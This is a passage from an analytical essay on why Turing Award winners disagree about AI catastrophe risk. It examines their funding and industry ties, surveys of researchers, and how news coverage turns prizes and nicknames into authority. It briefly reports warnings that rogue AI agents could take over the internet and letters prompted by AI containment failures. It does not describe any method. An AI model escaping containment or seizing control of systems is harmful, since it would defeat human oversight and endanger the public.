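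| Bengio | Université de Montréal; Mila, the research institute he founded, as scientific director until March 2025; LawZero since June 2025 | Co-founded Element AI in 2016, which the software company ServiceNow agreed to buy in 2020; LawZero's first donors included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute |
| LeCun | New York University; Facebook, now Meta, 2013 to 2025 | His own company, AMI Labs |
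| Sutton | University of Alberta; DeepMind's Edmonton laboratory, 2017 to 2023; then Keen Technologies, an AI start-up | Co-founded Oak Lab |
| Barto | University of Massachusetts Amherst, now retired | Mainly public research grants |
| Pearl | University of California, Los Angeles | Mainly public research grants |
| Yao | Princeton until 2004; Tsinghua University since then | The Chinese state funds Tsinghua; the city of Shanghai backs the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which he leads |
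| Hellman | Stanford, now retired | Mainly public research grants |
| Sifakis | CNRS, France's national research organisation | The French state |

Some funders have supported people on both sides. Canada pays for a programme of AI research chairs. When its organisers asked the government to renew it, they named Hinton, Bengio and Sutton among its leading researchers, according to paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site. Google provides all the money for the Turing Award, so six of the nine have shared a prize it funded.

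Bengio is the only one of the three 2018 winners who never took a job with a technology giant, as Fortune noted in May 2023. Two years before he became alarmed, he sold his stake in the company he co-founded. Yao depends more than the others on a government that is trying to lead the world in AI. His warnings don't seem to have put him at odds with it, since senior Chinese officials agreed to hear the red lines that he and his colleagues proposed in Beijing.

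### The charge that companies buy reassurance

Research in other fields gives good reason to take this charge seriously. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language software, cites an analysis of nutrition science in which studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as those with no industry money to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

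AI companies also control the data that outsiders would need to study their products, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains. They own most of the computers too. In February 2026 Hinton told a Canadian Senate committee that professors now have two jobs, doing research and dealing with a big company to get the resources for it. He gave the example of a student who could have 100 specialised chips to himself at the Vector Institute in Toronto, but left to work for Elon Musk, where he could have 100,000 (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026).

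*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article that called for more evidence before governments regulate AI heavily. It found that five of the article's 17 writers had company ties they hadn't disclosed. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research.

LeCun was not one of the 17, and his job at Meta was always public. Still, his opinions suited his employer for 12 years. Meta published the weights of its best-known models, so rules against releasing powerful models would have hurt it more than most of its rivals. We would expect this fit if Meta had influenced him, but also if it had hired a man who already favoured open research.

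Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially in 2020, when the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Google later forced out Mitchell too. She said Hinton was skipping over harms such as discrimination and hate speech "to worry about something farther off".

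Hinton told CNN that week that Gebru's concerns were less serious than the prospect of machines taking over. Even if they were, he could still have defended her for raising them. He was franker with the senators three years later, saying that bias in AI didn't worry him so much and that this might be because he is "an old, White male". Mitchell's complaint is therefore fair, but it doesn't show that Hinton hid a fear of extinction while Google was paying him. By his own account, he didn't have that fear until early 2023.

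### The charge that fear pays

In March 2023 Sutton refused Bengio's request to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) quotes him calling the open letters "a concerted effort in a very deliberate way" to change which opinions the public finds acceptable. Sutton had read books by the best-known writers on AI catastrophe, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and said he found no argument in them, only people "using all the levers to generate fear". He didn't accuse anyone of making money from it then, but in 2025 he claimed that people who benefit had stoked the fear.

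Brownell found that the organisations behind the 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement had both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close links with effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use their money and careers to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists now work on AI risk. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University told Brownell that having so much of this kind of funding available had probably influenced what junior researchers chose to study.

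The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, answered that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020. Bengio said he had no affiliation with either organisation and did not consider himself an effective altruist. He also said his work on the letters was essential to protecting democracy and humanity's future.

Bengio's answer is weaker today, because LawZero has since accepted money from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The money came two years after his first warnings and can't have caused them, but LawZero now depends partly on donors who share his fears. It may also have something to sell one day. Patriquin (2025), in *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem*, sees a possible business in AI guardrails and points out that LawZero's chief executive previously oversaw the sale of an AI company.

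LeCun has gone further than Sutton. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, and called the movement "super toxic". He also pointed out that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

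Even if LeCun is right about Anthropic, the charge doesn't fit the prize-winners well. Hinton told the senators that Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto, had encouraged him to take an interest in safety several years earlier, and he attributes his fear to what he learned about digital networks. Pearl's worry comes from his ideas about curiosity. Belonging to the effective altruism movement might explain why someone first heard an argument about AI, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

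Sutton and LeCun also disagree about whether fear of AI is profitable. LeCun told Forlini that warnings from Amodei and Altman were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be partly right, because the same fears can bring a non-profit organisation donations and lose a company customers. But if LeCun is right that the warnings harm AI companies, profit is a poor explanation for why their leaders give them.

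### The complaint from Canada's AI industry

Several prominent people in Canadian technology agree with LeCun that warnings are bad for business. In December 2025 they told Patriquin that Hinton and Bengio had damaged the reputation of Canada's AI industry and made the country slower to adopt AI. The most outspoken was Nicole Janssen, co-founder of the AI consultancy AltaML, who sits with Bengio on the government's AI advisory council. She argued that scaremongering had left Canadians knowing too little about AI and therefore using it less.

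The evidence for this is thin. A 2025 KPMG survey ranked Canada behind all but a handful of countries in AI training and literacy, but Patriquin himself leaves open whether that is a coincidence. People in other countries have also heard Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, so the warnings can't easily explain why Canada would lag behind. Janssen also sells AI services, and in 2023 she had told Brownell she was relieved that Canadian policymakers didn't seem to be fixating on the doomsday message. She may have been right both times, if the message reached the public but didn't sway the government.

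Bengio told Patriquin that scientists have a duty to warn people when they see significant risks in their field, and that AI has to be safe and reliable if the industry is to keep growing. Hinton has a reason to want Canadian AI companies to do well, since he invested in one, Cohere. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called talk of AI causing extinction "detached from the reality" in 2023, and was still disputing doomsday predictions at a conference in September 2026, according to *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026). Hinton has kept giving his warnings. He told the senators that Canada should have strong regulations on testing chatbots, though he said friends of his with a chatbot company "won't like me for saying this".

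### Which changed first, the job or the opinion?

If money shaped the winners' opinions, we would expect their opinions to change after their sources of income did. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Sutton have all changed jobs since the end of 2022, so we can roughly test this.

- Hinton changed his mind in early 2023, while he was still at Google, and left that May.
- Bengio became alarmed in the months after ChatGPT appeared. He gave up the leadership of Mila and started LawZero about two years later.
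- LeCun was already dismissing the danger in 2019, when he worked for Facebook. He had the same opinion in October 2026, after he had left.
- Sutton gave a talk on succession in 2022, while DeepMind employed him. BetaKit reports that Google's parent company closed his laboratory in 2023 during wider layoffs. He has kept his view at both of the companies he has worked for since then.

Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Sutton have all changed jobs, but none of them adopted a new opinion afterward. Hinton and Bengio had changed their opinions beforehand, and LeCun and Sutton kept theirs.

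This is fairly good evidence that their recent jobs didn't cause their present views, but it doesn't rule out an older influence. LeCun joined Facebook in 2013, when hardly anyone was asking him about extinction, so there are few earlier opinions to compare with his later ones. He has also moved from one company with an interest in the question to another, AMI Labs, which is building the kind of system he says will be both more capable and safer than language models. Its success depends on persuading investors and customers that he is right.

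Unlike the other seven winners, LeCun and Sutton have each recently started a company to build the successor to language models. Long before either company existed, critics had suggested that money mattered. This shared trait therefore deserves more weight than the decade of their doctorates, which nobody had proposed as an explanation in advance. If founding such a company were unrelated to opinion, the chance that the two founders among the nine would be LeCun and Sutton would be 1 in 36.

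However, the result depends on how we define an industry tie. If we count everyone who has worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory since 2013, the group also includes Hinton, along with LeCun and Sutton. A random group of three would include both LeCun and Sutton 1 time in 12, so this is weak evidence that industry ties explain the split.

### Influence, choice and silence

Even a real link between industry ties and opinion could have several causes. A salary or shares might gradually change what a scientist believes. Scientists might instead choose employers who suit the beliefs they already have. Or a job might limit what they say in public without changing their beliefs.

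The winners' careers best support the explanation that their views influenced their choice of work. Somebody who thinks AI can be made safe, or who welcomes digital successors, will be more willing to found a company that builds it. Hinton and Sutton have also made other career choices on principle. Hinton left the United States for Toronto in 1987 partly because he disliked the military's role in funding AI research, and Sutton told BetaKit that he wouldn't work on AI for the military.

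Hinton is the best example of a job limiting what a winner said. When he left Google, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and added that it had acted very responsibly. Loyalty seems to have restrained him more than any contract did. OpenAI, by contrast, asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned, Vox reported in 2024. The company then abandoned the practice. There is no public evidence that any of the nine winners signed a similar agreement.

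If an employer limits what someone says, that person should also speak differently after leaving. LeCun could have voiced any worries he had hidden at Meta after he left, but he has instead become harsher about people who warn of catastrophe. Hinton did start to speak freely once he left Google, but he didn't adopt every position of the people who welcomed his warnings. In February 2024 he explained that he hadn't signed the pause letter because he didn't think slowing down would solve the problem, according to The Logic. Two years later he told the senators that AI had too many good uses for a slowdown to be possible. He didn't join the calls to slow down until September 2026.

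A former employer can still affect someone's sympathies. When a senator asked Hinton about an AI company that had not alerted anyone to the killer in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, he said his time at Google let him see the companies' side. He guessed that thousands of other users had profiles just as frightening. His connections also make him more worried in some respects, because many of his former students work at the leading companies and tell him AI is improving very fast.

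### Company heads who warn about their own products

Some of the people with the most to gain from AI are also among the loudest in warning about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. This is a serious problem for the simple claim that industry money makes people dismiss the danger.

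On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that companies need to pace the development of their models, and warned that rogue agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds AI models, replied that "Dario is right". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman and Hassabis agreed the same day. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

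Critics also see self-interest here. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written in their favour. In 2023, Amir Hajian of the Toronto company Arteria AI had already told Brownell that strict regulation would let big companies "build a moat". If following safety rules cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would need twice that revenue.

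Sacks's challenge is a fair test, because endorsing a slower pace is much easier than adopting one. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and launched his own AI company a few months later. Amodei also qualified his proposal, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed. But regulatory capture doesn't explain everything, because leaders who tell the public that their products could cause a disaster also encourage politicians who want to ban those products. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a ban that month.

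"Industry ties" is too broad a category because companies have different interests. A company with a leading model might gain from expensive rules, while a start-up or a publisher of open models would probably lose. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips throughout the industry, urged developers to "run as fast as you can" when Amodei was calling for a slowdown, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). LeCun's views suited Meta's interests, but Sutton's didn't match the public position of DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis. David Silver, Sutton's former student, also worked for DeepMind, and he signed the same statement as Hassabis.

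### Company and university researchers in surveys

Surveys cover more people, but few of them have much in common with a prize-winner. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more sceptical than academics, rating the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated 0.30 points higher on a five-point scale. The industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that only 14 people from industry answered, while the academic averages fit a group of 55. If answers varied as much within each group as in the whole sample, the margin of error on the 0.30 gap is about plus or minus 0.7. The real difference could therefore be large, or academics could be the more sceptical group.

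Other answers in the same survey point the opposite way. Company respondents agreed less than academics that safety work wastes time (1.86 versus 2.29) and that AGI is too far away to worry about (2.93 versus 3.18). These gaps are also within the margin of error. "Industry" here covers anyone doing machine learning for a company, including a bank's fraud-detection engineer, who has much less at stake in the debate than the founder of an AI laboratory.

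People's choices about where to spend their time can produce far larger gaps. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event gave a mean risk estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023. The question was worded slightly differently, and AI had improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys, but much of the gap probably reflects who decided to attend. Companies and safety organisations also attract people who already agree with them, so even large differences between their staff wouldn't show that the employer had changed anyone's mind.

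## How does the press turn a prize into authority?

Most people learn what the winners think from news reports. Reporters and editors decide which winners to quote, how to introduce them and whom to quote alongside them. These decisions can give an opinion about human extinction the prestige of a technical prize.

### A reason to call

Editors like a reason to run a story today, which journalists call a news peg. ACM supplied one on 5 March 2025, when it announced that Barto and Sutton had won the Turing Award. In a press release, *U of A computing science professor & Amii fellow wins 'Nobel Prize'*, the University of Alberta invited journalists to meet Sutton at ten o'clock the next morning. The release also correctly listed Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as earlier Canadian winners, but gave Hinton's first name as "Gregory".

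ACM honoured Barto and Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, but in the interviews that followed they gave their opinions on American research funding, the motives of AI companies and whether people should be afraid of AI.

Famous winners also tend to win again, and each award gives the press a new reason to write about them. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with four other people, including Jensen Huang and Fei-Fei Li, according to GZERO Media's *AI pioneers share prestigious engineering prize* (2025). Hinton already had the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize. All three prizes honour much the same work on neural networks, but a reader who sees them listed together could easily mistake them for three separate checks on his judgement. The sociologist Robert Merton named this piling up of credit the Matthew effect in 1968.

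Reporters can start a story without a prizewinner, however, as they did in September 2026 with warnings from company insiders. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press report, began with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace and with two former Anthropic safety researchers who thought the threat to humanity was getting too little attention. Hinton helped to keep the story going the next day, when Wood, writing for an insurance trade site, reported his reaction under a headline that called him "Godfather of AI" and left out his name.

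### The Nobel Prize of computing and the godfathers of AI

Few readers have heard of the Turing Award, so reporters compare it with a prize they know. ACM encourages the comparison by mentioning in its press release that people often call the award the "Nobel Prize in Computing". The Associated Press used a similar phrase in *AI pioneers win computer science's top prize* (2025).

The comparison is fair as a measure of prestige, but readers can't learn from it what the winner did. When Fortune (2024) covered the Venice statement on AI risk, it wrote that the three Turing Award winners involved had "helped spearhead the research and development of AI". That describes Hinton and Bengio well, but the third winner, Yao, won for his work on the theory of computation.

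An odder example is BusinessLive's *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* (October 2023), about a call for stricter control of AI that Hinton and Yao had signed. The laureate in the headline was Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had won the economics prize for research on how people make decisions. Hinton had not yet won his Nobel Prize. Kahneman's extensive knowledge of why people misjudge risks was relevant, but a reader of the headline would probably have pictured a physicist or a computer scientist.

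The nickname "godfather of AI" is vaguer still. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from November 2026, explains that it refers to Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. Because LeCun is one of them, editors can use the same nickname in headlines for opposite stories. In October 2026 a headline about LeCun described an AI "godfather" with "zero concerns" about extinction. The same month Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, reported on an open letter that Hinton and Bengio had signed. Someone who knew the trio and read only that headline could have concluded that LeCun had changed his mind.

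Sutton objected to this way of thinking on the day of his award. "There are no authorities in science," he told the head of his institute. The institute published the conversation (Sutton and Linke, 2025) under a title that begins "TURING AWARD WINNER".

### Ten people and most of the mentions

Reporters also go back to people whom other reporters have quoted. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 factsheet from a journalism research centre at Oxford, measured the extent of this. The researchers searched Google Scholar for people with academic email addresses who listed AI or a related field as their speciality, and took the 150 most cited in each of the UK and the US. They counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets mentioned each person in connection with AI between 1980 and September 2019.

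| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Share of news mentions going to the ten most mentioned scholars | 76.9% | 70% |
| Those scholars' share of academic citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Share of news mentions going to the ten most cited scholars | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| Those scholars' share of academic citations | 27.4% | 20.2% |
| Scholars with no news mentions at all | 61.7% | 56% |

In the British sample, the ten favourites averaged about 47 times as many mentions each as the other 140 scholars, and in the American sample about 33 times as many. The ten most cited scholars make up 6.7% of each sample. In Britain they got roughly the share of mentions that ten scholars picked at random would get, and in the US about half that. Academic standing, at least as measured by citations, did not predict who appeared in the news.

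The 49 scholars with an industry affiliation, 16% of the total, received 64.8% of the press mentions, about nine times as many each as the others. After adjusting for citations, field, gender and length of career, the researchers estimated a ratio of about 35 in the UK and 21 in the US, but warned that these estimates were very uncertain. Companies employ press officers who send journalists story ideas, and one British reporter received at least one email mentioning AI nearly every day. But companies hire scientists who are already famous, so fame may also lead to industry ties.

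The study is limited as evidence about prize-winners because it did not test whether prizes bring coverage, left out scholars working in Canada, such as Hinton and Bengio, and ended before the arguments of 2023. It does show that a few people can dominate the news without being the ones their colleagues cite most. Even a specialist paper, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), summarises the study as finding that the ten most *cited* scholars take up 70% of the media space, which is nearly the opposite of what the study found.

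Journalists interviewed by the Reuters Institute gave practical reasons for using the same sources repeatedly. Finding a new source takes time, and that person may say nothing usable. One reporter said that journalists stick, maybe for too long, with somebody who speaks well and has "a plausible manner". A tabloid reporter admitted to taking quotations from other outlets' articles and rewriting the text around them, so one interview can put a scientist in several papers.

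Quoting whoever has been quoted before can, on its own, make one scientist much more prominent than an equally good one. Suppose newspapers have quoted two equally good scientists once each, and each new reporter picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to how often each has been quoted so far. After many articles, a given scientist's share of the quotations is equally likely to be any figure from 0% to 100%, so there is a 40% chance that one of the two has more than four-fifths of them. If reporters had tossed a coin each time, the shares would almost certainly be close to half.

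A small number of reporters also write a large share of the stories. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of four British and American outlets in which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles on AI over 11 years. Metz also wrote the May 2023 New York Times article announcing that Hinton had left Google. Its headline called Hinton "The Godfather of A.I."

### Has the choice of sources changed since ChatGPT?

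Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular, free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Software labelled each sentence about AI with the kind of situation it described, such as a warning, and who was speaking. After the launch, coverage rose tenfold, centred more on experts and political leaders, and linked AI with danger more often.

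The period includes the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, and it ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The change therefore reflects what experts were doing as well as what reporters preferred. A newspaper that reports a warning signed by hundreds of scientists will quote more experts and mention more danger, whatever its usual practice.

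Vicsek and colleagues (2026) examined three leading American newspapers and found a more positive tone in articles where only AI developers or vendors spoke. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023, which found more critical reporting than people had assumed. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* draws on a wider range of research and reaches a more negative conclusion. It says industry sources tend to lead the coverage and reporters often take claims about the technology at face value.

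The working paper *AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026) analyses how five newspapers have used and presented AI experts over more than seven decades. Its preliminary results point to a shift in the types of experts the newspapers consult, and in their nationality and gender. The abstract doesn't give the direction or size of the shift, so it doesn't yet show whether the newspapers now consult a wider range of experts.

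### The same names with the opposite message

In *Entraîner l'actualité*, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues studied Canadian press coverage of AI, including coverage of Hinton and Bengio. They analysed 7,244 articles published between 2012 and 2021 in La Presse, Le Devoir, the Globe and Mail, the Toronto Star and Maclean's. They used software to identify the people and organisations named and to sort the articles by theme, and they interviewed 14 journalists.

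*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), an English summary, reports that Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times, in 344 articles, or about one article in 21. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, appeared more often. The critic of AI mentioned most often was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and no critical AI researcher had more than 40. Hinton was more prominent in the English papers and Bengio in the French ones.

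The three argued that newspapers relied too heavily on Bengio, Hinton, the computer scientist Joëlle Pineau and the entrepreneur Jean-François Gagné. They wrote that the scientists in this group used interviews to advocate developing and using AI, and had a vested interest in its success. Most articles treated AI as a business story, and nearly 45% of the coverage in the French papers appeared in the business pages. One journalist said reporters present new technologies in a very "wow" way about 90% of the time.

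This summary appeared on 20 April 2023. Less than two weeks later, news broke that Hinton had left Google to warn about AI. Since then the press has kept calling Hinton and Bengio, who now talk about catastrophe. In 2023 the Canadian researchers wanted newspapers to quote more critics, but by December 2025 business people were complaining that Hinton and Bengio were too critical. According to The Logic, Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the non-profit Partnership on AI, worried about the effects of the "AI catastrophe narrative", while Benjamin Bergen of the Council of Canadian Innovators said that people without optimism for the future shouldn't work in technology.

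Editors presumably wanted Canada's best-known AI scientists, whatever their views, and those scientists went from optimism in 2018 to pessimism in 2023. The amount of coverage a view gets is therefore poor evidence of how many researchers hold it. If Hinton and Bengio had stayed hopeful and two less famous Canadians had become alarmed instead, Canadian readers would probably have heard far less about extinction, although just as many scientists would have feared it.

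The two periods differ less than this suggests, because Bengio never promoted AI uncritically. He helped launch the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI in 2018. Dandurand and colleagues, however, considered "responsible AI" too vague and voluntary to restrain companies. They also disliked the coverage of the pause letter, and thought that alarm about a distant future had crowded out attention to existing harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers.

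### When winners disagree

Another article by the Canadian team, *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), argued that routine reporting had cooled disputes about AI before the public noticed them. Since 2023, however, the press has kept up its coverage of a dispute among people it already liked to quote. On 3 May 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that not everyone thought the situation so dire. By the end of that month, Fortune (2023) had followed an account of Bengio's fears with a section on what "the other 'godfathers'" thought.

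A quarrel between old friends who shared a prize is easy to understand without mathematics, and reporting it seems fair because both sides get a hearing. Such reporting risks false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. The best-known example is press coverage of climate change. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that about half of the articles on the subject gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were warming the planet and the view that the warming was natural, although scientists had largely agreed on the first.

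Setting Hinton against LeCun distorts the disagreement, though it isn't quite false balance in this sense, because AI researchers have reached no such agreement. LeCun makes up half of a two-person panel, although he is the only one of the nine winners who considers the danger negligible. The panel leaves out researchers whose estimates fall between the two men's, as the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey does.

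It also encourages readers to decide which man they trust, since both have the same prize and the same nickname. Readers would learn more from what the two disagree about, such as whether engineers can set a machine's objective in advance and whether the first serious failures will be small. Reporters can cover this in the same space. O'Brien's headline at least gave readers an idea of the numbers by using the words "wave", for the warnings, and "not everyone".

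### Names at the top of the list

Campaigners understand how reporters choose names. In October 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (Kervin, 2026) described a request from "Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and more than 400 colleagues" to disconnect hacking-capable AI models from the internet by default. Landymore, apparently writing about the same letter, added that it called for an international body to set containment measures. Kervin's description names only two of the more than 400 signatories.

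The proposal was about computer security, and neither man is a specialist in it. Any security engineers who signed it could have better explained whether it would work. But campaigners have little reason to put them first if editors are more likely to cover a letter from the godfathers of AI.

When the press covers a statement signed by a prizewinner, the organisers get attention, reporters get a credential that fits in a headline, and signatories reach people who would never read their papers. The coverage also makes each warning from a famous person look like a new event, even when that person has signed similar statements before.

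### The warning of March 2025

The coverage of Barto and Sutton's award shows how one man's remark can become a joint warning when he shares a prize. The Financial Times interviewed both men and ran the piece on 5 March 2025 under the headline "Turing Award winners warn over unsafe deployment of AI models", which attributed the warning to both of them from the start.

The quotations are less evenly shared. Barto made the complaint about releasing software without safeguards, the comparison to an untested bridge, and the criticism of commercial motives. heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*, a German account of the interview, reports that both men objected to the pace of development and the race between companies, but it quotes only Barto directly on safety or profit. Sutton dismissed the companies' talk of AGI as hype. He added that the world had plenty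 of problems, but too much intelligence was not one of them.

Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment* (2025) attributed the bridge comparison to Barto. Weatherbed, in The Verge, attributed it to both Barto and Sutton, then mentioned the warnings of Hinton and Bengio and the 2023 statement on extinction. Her headline had the latest winners warning "again", which makes sense only if Turing Award winners are one group with one message. Maruccia, in *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize the "unsafe" state of AI development*, also attributed the comparison to both men, in a harsher tone.

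Other reporters heard something quite different that week. The table compares the accounts.

| Report | Who compared AI companies to careless bridge builders | What readers learned about Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| Slashdot | Barto | He and Barto warned about unsafe AI; he called AGI talk hype |
| heise online | Barto | He called AGI talk hype and expects AI to do good; the warning is not about doomsday |
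| Weatherbed | Both | He warned that companies don't test their products enough |
| Maruccia | Both | He harshly criticised AI companies and called AGI a marketing buzzword |
| Axios | Not mentioned | He and Barto both think current fears are overblown |
| BetaKit | Not mentioned | He thinks "doomers" are out of line |

A seventh version, *As Richard Sutton Wins Major Award, the Machine Learning Pioneer Shares Doubts* (Thomas, 2025), presented Sutton as a sceptic about today's AI. Amii, the institute where he works, then collected the coverage on one page, *Rich Sutton awarded A.M. Turing Award for Reinforcement Learning Research*, which lists both the headline about unsafe deployment and the one about doomers.

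None of these reports need be dishonest, since Barto's complaint about careless companies is compatible with doubts about extinction. But Sutton's remarks to BetaKit make the joint warning harder to believe. He agreed that people should be afraid of others believing chatbots' errors, but he called this "a problem with people being gullible" and not with the technology, whereas Barto blamed the companies. Sutton may have agreed with Barto during the Financial Times interview, but none of these accounts quotes him making Barto's complaint.

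Weatherbed's readers would have counted four of the five recent winners in deep learning and reinforcement learning as worried, with only LeCun against. BetaKit's readers would have counted two as worried, two as dismissive and Barto as unknown. Such counts can easily differ because the word "dangers" covers both a faulty chatbot and the end of humanity. The quotations also changed. The English version of the heise online article has Barto objecting to "Making software available to millions of people without safety precautions", apparently because his words were translated into German and back.

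### Who pays the reporters?

Shaun Raviv interviewed Bengio for CBS News in November 2026, and the article introduces Bengio as the most cited scientist alive and one of the three godfathers of AI. Raviv is a Tarbell Fellow, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that supports news coverage of AI, funds his position, according to a note beside his name.

The note lets readers take the funding into account, but it doesn't identify Tarbell's donors. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, depends partly on donors who share his fears. If some of those donors also funded Tarbell, they would be supporting both Bengio and the reporter who interviewed him, and readers couldn't tell from the note. Donors could influence coverage without seeing a draft, by paying for reporters on one subject and not another.

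A subsidy isn't evidence of slanted reporting, though, since it may simply give a newsroom someone with time to learn the subject. The Canadian researchers' first recommendation was to invest in technology journalism, because the business desks that covered AI were often poorly equipped to investigate its effects on society. Industry also influences articles that have no note at the top. Some reporters the Reuters Institute interviewed regularly built stories on company press releases, and reporters who do this seldom say so at the byline.

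One way to look for an effect would be to count how often fellows and their colleagues at the same outlets quote people who worry about catastrophe and people who don't. A difference might not come from the fellowship, because reporters who already worry about AI are more likely to apply for a fellowship in covering it.

### Do famous names change readers' minds?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how headlines about AI affect public concern in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The first group became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more in any case. This partly reassures critics who fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination or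 fraud, though it doesn't show that newspapers still give those subjects enough space.

The experiments tested the message, not the messenger's fame. Research on climate change comes closer to measuring the effect of expert opinion. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that telling Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 13 percentage points. Their own beliefs and worries changed much less. Campaigners could not honestly use the same message about AI catastrophe, because the experts don't agree. In Field's survey of AI researchers, reading a warning by Stuart Russell had no clear effect, but these readers knew the subject and had less reason to rely on a famous name.

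Researchers would need a different design to separate the prize's effect from the argument's. They could show everyone the same warning but vary its source: a computer scientist, a Turing Award winner, "the godfather of AI" or Hinton by name. If the label shifted concern by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small but plausible amount, they would need about 1,570 people per version, or roughly 6,300 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting it. They could also add a version in which a second prize-winner disagrees, to see whether readers discount both men or side with the one they already preferred.

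### The case for quoting winners

Journalists have good reasons to call prize-winners. One reporter told the Canadian researchers that nobody could be better placed to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". Another said there is "only room for so much depth about technical issues". A reporter with an afternoon to write 600 words can't assess a proof about power-seeking agents, but can check in seconds that other scientists once judged a source outstanding.

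A prize is also a better way to choose a source than some alternatives. A committee of senior researchers chose Hinton, whereas a company's press office chooses which of its scientists to offer a reporter. Some winners have retired and have no product to sell. When people who spent their lives developing a technology say it frightens them, their change of mind is news, and an editor who ignored it in 2023 would have done readers a disservice.

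These reasons support quoting winners, but not quoting the same two or three every time or leaving out what they won for. "Yao, who won for the theory of computation" is hardly longer than "a Turing Award winner", and it lets readers judge how close his expertise is to the question. Varying the sources takes more effort, though the Reuters Institute suggests that even calling a different scientist at the same company would help. One British outlet had begun to record the gender of the people it quoted, because its reporters had noticed that they kept returning to certain sources. It could record sources' names in the same way.

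## How much should a prize-winner's opinion count?

Knowing what a winner won for helps only readers who also know what a forecast about AI catastrophe requires. Such a forecast, whether optimistic or pessimistic, combines judgements from several fields, and the prize-winning research covers only some of them.

| Knowledge the forecast needs | Who studies it | What the prize-winning work covers |
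|---|---|---|
| How networks learn and how fast they improve | Machine-learning researchers | Much of it, for Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Barto and Sutton |
| Whether trained systems acquire unwanted goals | Alignment researchers | Some of it, mainly through reinforcement learning |
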